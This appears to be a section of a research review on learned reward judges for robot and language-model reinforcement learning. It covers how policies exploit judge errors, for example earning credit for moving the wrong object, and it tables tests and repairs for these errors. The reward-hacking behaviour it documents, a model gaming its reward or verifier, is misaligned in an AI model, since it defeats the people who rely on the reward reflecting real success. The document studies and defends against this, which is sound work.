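Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for an error rate that training can tolerate. All of them trained language models, mostly on mathematics or programming, and checked finished answers. The most permissive result is a prediction by Rad and colleagues that, as long as J is positive, random errors only slow training down.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. Generating many more answers per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the errors. This does not disprove the prediction, which concerns unlimited training, but it suggests that extra computing power is a poor substitute for a better verifier.

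| Finding | Source | Errors independent of behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Training helps if more right answers than wrong ones pass, as a share of each | Rad and colleagues | Yes |
| More answers per problem do not make up for random errors | *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* | Yes |
| Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups costs at most 2 points | Gupta and Joshi | Yes |
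| Flipping 10% of individual rewards costs 3.0 to 4.7 points | Gupta and Joshi | Yes |
| Judges with up to 81% accuracy made a policy worse, and those with at least 92% improved it | Gupta and Joshi | No, these were real judges' errors |
| A rare trigger can ruin training, so the starting error rate does not predict the result | Egashira and colleagues | No |

The 81% and 92% figures come closest to a usable threshold, but they don't transfer to other tasks. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a judge that rejects everything is 95% accurate but gives the policy no learning signal. A single threshold also can't describe results like CriticHack's, where success and wrong-object failures both rose.

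Higher judge accuracy can also do little to improve the trained model. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the false-positive rate nor J predicts what happens when a policy can trigger the errors. No published false-positive rate is known to be safe for such errors.

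### CriticHack's check before training

Luo and colleagues developed a test that looks for one kind of exploitable error in advance. It has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the judge.
4. Flag the judge if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

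The competitors are all rollouts on the drawer task, but only the correct stacks in cube stacking.

The team applied the check in nine studies, and its prediction held in all nine. They made seven of these predictions before training. The table shows seven of the studies, and its last column gives how many percentage points more wrong-object failures rose than they did with training on the true reward. The repaired Robometer gives no credit for moving the wrong object.

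| Task and judge | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competitors | Flagged? | Prediction made | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | After training | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | Before | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | Before | 9.2 |
| Second drawer study, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | After training | 5.3 |
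| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | Before | 0.0 |
| Stacking with the decoy in the favored position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | Before | 68.8 |
| The same stacking task, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | Before | 0.0 |

The other two studies are the stacking arrangements in which training against Robometer eliminated wrong-object failures. The check had not flagged either of them.

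The check predicts the direction of the change better than its size. On the drawer task, the gap between the two averages was 0.29 for Robometer and 0.07 for its recipe, yet both raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 points. The gap is more informative when the judge stays the same. In the simpler drawer runs that trained only a selector on Robometer's scores, the gap's correlation with the measured change was 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

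The check needs 120 to 512 rollouts, while one main training run uses 5,040. In simulation, the program can label them automatically. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos, which is practical for one round of testing but not for a whole training run. On the Franka arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's rollouts. The check would therefore flag Robometer there too, but nobody has trained a policy on that arm to test the prediction.

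Seven correct predictions in a row are good evidence that the check works for wrong-object failures in similar settings, since guessing by coin toss would get all seven right only 1 time in 128. They are much weaker evidence about other judges and other kinds of failure, because one group ran all nine studies, on two tasks, and eight of them used Robometer in some form.

The check also covers only failure types that someone has named beforehand. A team that counts only wrong-object failures will not notice that the judge rewards a peg that stops short of the hole. Because the check compares averages, it can also miss a failure type that becomes dominant only under strong optimization.

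The check cannot detect behavior that the starting policy never shows. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has only about a 40% chance of appearing in a test of 512. If a failure never appears in a test of that size, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.6%, and training can amplify something that rare. The check is best suited to short or gentle training that starts from a policy whose failures are already varied.

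### Measurements before and during training

The evidence supports measuring a judge's errors separately for each type of failure. Every failure has a true value of 0, so the judge's score for it equals the error. The average error over all failures will look low if most of them are obvious.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a starting list of cases to test: a movement that has no effect, a wrong destination or other broken condition, a goal that the robot reaches and then undoes, and a camera view that hides the outcome. They tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering recordings, but none signaled when the decisive view was missing. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress. Liang and colleagues conclude that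 the harder a policy optimizes against a judge, the more accurate the judge needs to be.

The rollouts should come from the policy the team intends to train, on its own robot and in its own scenes. Otherwise both the success rate and the mix of failures will be wrong. The starting policy may not show the failures that matter, so it also makes sense to run a short training trial and label some of the results. Experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues support this indirectly, because their more useful labels came from outputs that optimization against the judge would favor.

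The highest-scoring of those rollouts should get the most labels, because strong optimization moves the policy toward them. If a person checks 59 randomly chosen rollouts from the top of the score range and all of them are real successes, the success rate there is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Even one failure lowers that bound and provides an example of what the judge overrates. A random sample from the full range is still needed to estimate the judge's overall error rates and to find successes it rejects.

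Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Checking in between as well would let the team catch a problem in time to stop the run. In a 40-iteration run like CriticHack's, labeling 60 high-scoring rollouts at the start and after every ten iterations would take 300 labels, about 6% of the number of rollouts in the run.

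## Repairs to the judge and to the training

A team that finds a judge overrating certain failures can repair the judge or change how training uses its scores. Almost all the repairs below concern retrospective verdicts, and researchers have tested only some of them by training a policy.

### Putting unnamed objects back

For the wrong-drawer problem, Luo and colleagues hide the wrong drawer's movement from the judge. The simulator saves its state during each attempt, and afterward the program produces a new set of pictures:

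1. It restores the state saved at each of the eight frames that the judge scores.
2. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting pose. In the drawer task these are the upper and lower drawers, and in stacking it is the decoy cube.
3. It renders the picture again, leaving the robot and the named objects where they were.
4. It gives the eight new frames to Robometer with the same instruction and uses the score as the reward.

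A robot that pulled the wrong drawer now appears to have pulled nothing. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The table shows the results of training in simulation and how the trained policies performed on the real Franka arm.

| Reward | Simulation: change in success | Simulation: change in wrong-object failures | Robot: success | Robot: wrong-object failures |
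|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, original frames | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, re-rendered frames | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The reward from re-rendered frames did about as well as the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where training on the original frames had raised wrong-object failures to 69%, three runs on re-rendered frames eliminated those failures and raised success from 19% to 82%.

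The robot result is less certain. The 95% interval for the reduction in wrong-object failures is wide, from about 3 to 23 percentage points. The team also tested the re-rendered policies after the others, so a change in the set-up could have contributed to the reduction.

A control experiment confirms that the repair depends on moving the objects back. When the team re-rendered the frames without moving anything, the three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object failures in 128 attempts.

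The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks every object's position. To use it on real recordings, a team would have to edit the video convincingly, probably with another model that makes its own errors. The method also doesn't fix Robometer's other mistakes, such as any credit for a named drawer that is only partly open.

Re-rendering also hides side effects, so a policy could knock over every unnamed object without losing reward. With re-rendering, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm, regardless of what happened to the middle drawer, still rose by 4.7 percentage points. It rose by 5.0 points under the true reward, which also ignores the upper drawer.

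### Simpler fixes that failed

Luo and colleagues also examined three less demanding remedies, one of which was gentler optimization. In their second drawer study, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after 10 of the 40 iterations. By the end, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping early would have given up most of the gain in success, and wrong-object failures had already begun to rise by iteration 10.

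Another repair was to subtract the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under "open the middle drawer", to try to cancel the credit for opening any drawer. But naming the wrong drawer raised the scores of real successes and hardly changed those of wrong-object failures, so the subtraction usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes (AUROC 0.19).

The third repair gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer further than that. Training with this rule cut success from 17% to 5%. A looser limit, such as the 20 mm that defines a wrong-object failure, might have still rewarded most of those successes.

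### Searching for a better instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' Demo2Reward rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts, without changing the judge's weights. It needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations, with each moment labeled to show whether the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so three demonstrations produce hundreds of labeled clips.

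A second VLM then receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labeled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. It proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves

TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects. The search repeats this step 100 times. The resulting instructions describe what success looks like and what to ignore. One instruction describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks red to the VLM when it is next to the gripper.

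The small weight on TPR means the score penalizes false positives heavily, but it also lets searches get stuck on instructions that make the judge always answer "no". On the can-moving task, such an instruction scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, while the original instruction scored 0.749. To score higher than 1.00, an instruction must recognize some successes while passing almost no unfinished clips. One that recognized every success but passed 1% of the unfinished clips would only tie. Searches that reached an always-"no" instruction rarely found a better one, so the team ran ten searches per task, using two sizes of VLM, and kept the best result. Each search takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and they can run in parallel.

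With the best instruction for the can task, the judge gave no false positives on these clips but recognized only 68.8% of successes. Its balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, so someone choosing by balanced accuracy would have kept the instruction that trained worse policies.

On the four simulated tasks described earlier, Demo2Reward raised the success rate by up to 40% and outperformed every other VLM reward tested. RoboReward and RoboCLIP, which compares the robot's video with a demonstration, failed on all four. GVL, which asks a VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each frame, solved some tasks, but both it and the original instruction fell far short of the true reward. Demo2Reward also improved the success rate with a second training algorithm.

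The real-robot task was to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, success was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that of policies trained on a hand-written success test. This result is an average of three runs on one task.

All the clips come from successful demonstrations, so the search mainly corrects a judge that declares success too early. None of the clips show a dropped object or the wrong object. The zero false-positive rate was also measured on the clips used in the search, and the errors could return with a new camera position or different lighting.

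### Showing the judge real failures

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that judges overrate bad behavior because robot datasets contain mostly successes. They compared three judges' rankings of real robot attempts with human evaluators' rankings. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. The judges ordered 72% to 77% correctly for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

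They then added failures to GVL's prompt, using GPT-5 as the VLM without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the judge also needed a failed attempt with a score at every moment, which improved accuracy by about 10%. To get those scores, they asked GPT-5 about a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit may be smaller on a new task.

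Developers can create failure examples more easily by shuffling or altering recordings of successes. Tian and colleagues doubt that these recordings capture what happens when a robot reacts to its own mistakes, but they support using them as a supplement. They did not compare the two kinds of failure by training the same judge on each. The FailBench comparison of specialists with their base models showed that training on failures can make a judge worse on unfamiliar recordings. For wrong-object errors, Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of the right action performed on the wrong object in the same scene.

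Tian and colleagues argue that measuring the judge's uncertainty cannot replace collecting failures, because nobody can calibrate a false-positive rate without negative examples. To the objection that cameras miss forces and touch, they reply that people judged the same attempts well without force or touch data. That is convincing for a spilled drink, but their seven task categories do not include insertion, where contact is hardest to see.

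### Cropping to the deciding region

Navasardyan and colleagues improved a judge by cropping the images it sees. A first VLM receives four frames and the instruction, and draws a box around the region that should show the outcome. The program then crops the fixed cameras' views to that box and passes them to the judge.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy on FailBench from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose most on a simulated set, from 0.69 to 0.80, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly. With cropping, the judge caught 15 of the 30 household failures, down from 17 without it.

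Each verdict now requires a second model call. Cropping could also create a new weakness, because the crop box depends on frames that the policy helps to produce. A policy might learn movements that leave the decisive evidence outside the box. Nobody has trained a policy against cropped views.

### Limiting how far training goes

KL penalties and early stopping limit how much training can exploit the judge's errors, but don't correct them. They help most when true success rises and then falls during training, provided someone measures it and can tell when to stop.

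Evidence from image generators on KL penalties is mixed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty mainly slows reward hacking. Once runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images showed similar faults. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive penalty reduced one such fault, blank white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high.

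An ordinary KL penalty cannot tell a deserved high score from an undeserved one, so a more selective penalty needs some other information.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses two additional reward models to find images that only the training reward rates highly. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image outscores on the other two models. It applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the largest differences, and periodically updates the penalty's reference policy. He, Ye and colleagues report that this reduces reward hacking without slowing learning. The method cannot flag an image that all three models overrate.

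### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that only one of them makes. A conservative score goes further and marks an attempt down when the judges disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers the common versions:

conservative score = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β) over the judges)

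When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is large, the formula gives the average of the scores. When β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. A weaker KL penalty therefore requires a larger deduction for disagreement among the scores.

Suppose three judges score a failed attempt 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.63, the lowest score is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.31 when β is 0.2. If the third judge also gives 0.9, all three rules give 0.9. A conservative score therefore does not protect against an error that all the judges share.

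Robot judges share some errors. Two of the 13 FailBench judges call almost everything a failure. The other 11 all misjudged the same 59 attempts, though some of those attempts may be mislabeled. If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such attempt.

Robometer and RoboReward also share the wrong-drawer error. On the same starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, and RoboReward gave them 0.95. Because neither score can exceed 1, the lower of the two must average at least 0.61 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.56, on these failures. Over all attempts, the lower score averages at most 0.32, which is Robometer's average. CriticHack's check would therefore flag even the most cautious combination of the two judges, which takes the lower score for each attempt.

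Training experiments with language models suggest the same thing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school mathematics from the average verdict of four evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but over long training it kept rising while true accuracy fell. No published experiment appears to have trained a robot policy on a conservative combination of VLM judges.

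### Retraining on the latest failures

The failures that remain after training can be harder to detect, even when the policy isn't trained on the judge's verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. Over several rounds, a program refitted the arm's controller to attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. A VLM also judged the attempts, but its verdicts weren't used in training.

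| Measure | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with the cube still held above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the judge passes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| All attempts in which such a failure fools the judge | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained controller made fewer mistakes, but more of them left the cube below the tray's rim, where a low camera cannot show the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. The refitting procedure caused part of the change, since refitting to all attempts, including failures, also raised the share passed to 41.4%. The original test set contained no cubes held below the rim, so it could not reveal this weakness. A judge retrained only on old failures could have the same weakness.

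Luo and colleagues provide the closest test of a judge trained on a policy's own failures. They fitted a small classifier to 384 drawer attempts labeled by the simulator. Of these attempts, 288 came from policies trained during development, including some optimized against learned rewards. In the second drawer study, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, nearly twice the gain from using Robometer, and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.2 points. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better than using the classifier alone.

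Such a classifier works for one task and needs new labels for the next, so it loses much of the convenience of a general judge. The team also froze it before the final runs, so the experiment did not test whether repeated retraining can keep up with a changing policy. Guo and colleagues' repaired VLM judge, described earlier, only selected attempts for imitation.

*FIERCE* (2026) applies a related idea to verdicts on actions that have not yet been taken. It predicts the risk that a candidate action will fail and uses that prediction as a penalty during training. The training mix also includes audited data and additional rollouts.

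### Auditing with people or sensors

In an audit, a person or a sensor determines the true outcome of a sample of attempts. This can reveal errors that every camera-based judge shares. A sensor can measure how far a drawer opened, and a force sensor can help confirm that a part is seated. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but none of the judges received them.

Random audits become less informative as the policy improves because they contain fewer failures. At the 97% success rate in the tray experiment, a sample of 60 attempts contains about two. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the judge on staged cases close to the boundary between success and failure, such as a cube held just above the tray floor. They also suggest reporting the judge's missed failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, because one can rise while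 the other falls.

Auditing a few attempts hardly changes what the policy learns unless the team acts on the results. In the earlier worked example, the judge scored successes 0.65 and some wrong-object failures 0.90. If an audit replaced the score with the true outcome in 5% of attempts, those failures would still earn 0.86 on average, and successes 0.67. Making success the better choice would require subtracting about 4 points from each overrated failure the audit catches, and such rare, large penalties would make the reward noisy. Audits are therefore more useful for monitoring a run than for correcting its rewards.

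If a sensor can measure every attempt, it can supply the reward in place of the VLM. That removes the VLM's errors, but the policy can still exploit a poorly chosen reward formula, as when a robot learned to set a peg down beside its hole.

### Which repairs have been tested in training

The table covers repairs to judges of real or simulated attempts. World models need separate repairs, such as retraining on recordings of the improved policy.

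| Repair | Error it addresses | Tested by training a policy? | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering with unnamed objects put back | Credit for moving the wrong object | Yes, in simulation, with the trained policies also tested on a robot | Needs a simulator and hides side effects |
| Demo2Reward's instruction search | Success declared too early | Yes, in simulation and on one real-robot task | Misses more successes and may not suit a new camera view |
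| Real failures as examples in the prompt | High scores for flawed attempts | No, fixed recordings only | Needs failed attempts and, for harder tasks, detailed scores |
| Cropping | Small details lost in a wide view | No, fixed recordings only | Adds a model call and barely helps with assembly |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Decline in true success under strong optimization | Yes, on robots, image generators and a video game | Also limits improvement and leaves the judge's errors |
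| KL penalty on disputed samples | High scores that other reward models do not support | Yes, on image generators only | Misses errors that the models share |
| Average of several judges | Errors that only one judge makes | Yes, on language models; on robots, only a majority vote on fixed recordings | Multiplies the computing cost and leaves shared errors |
| Conservative score from several judges | Errors that the judges disagree about | Not with robot VLM judges | Leaves shared errors and may reject unusual successes |
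| Classifier trained on the policy's own failures | Failures that a general judge overrates | Yes, in simulation | Needs labels for each task |
| Audits by people or sensors | Errors that camera-based judges share | Not as a repair, though the tray study measured a judge's misses during training | Costs labor or equipment and finds few failures once success is high |
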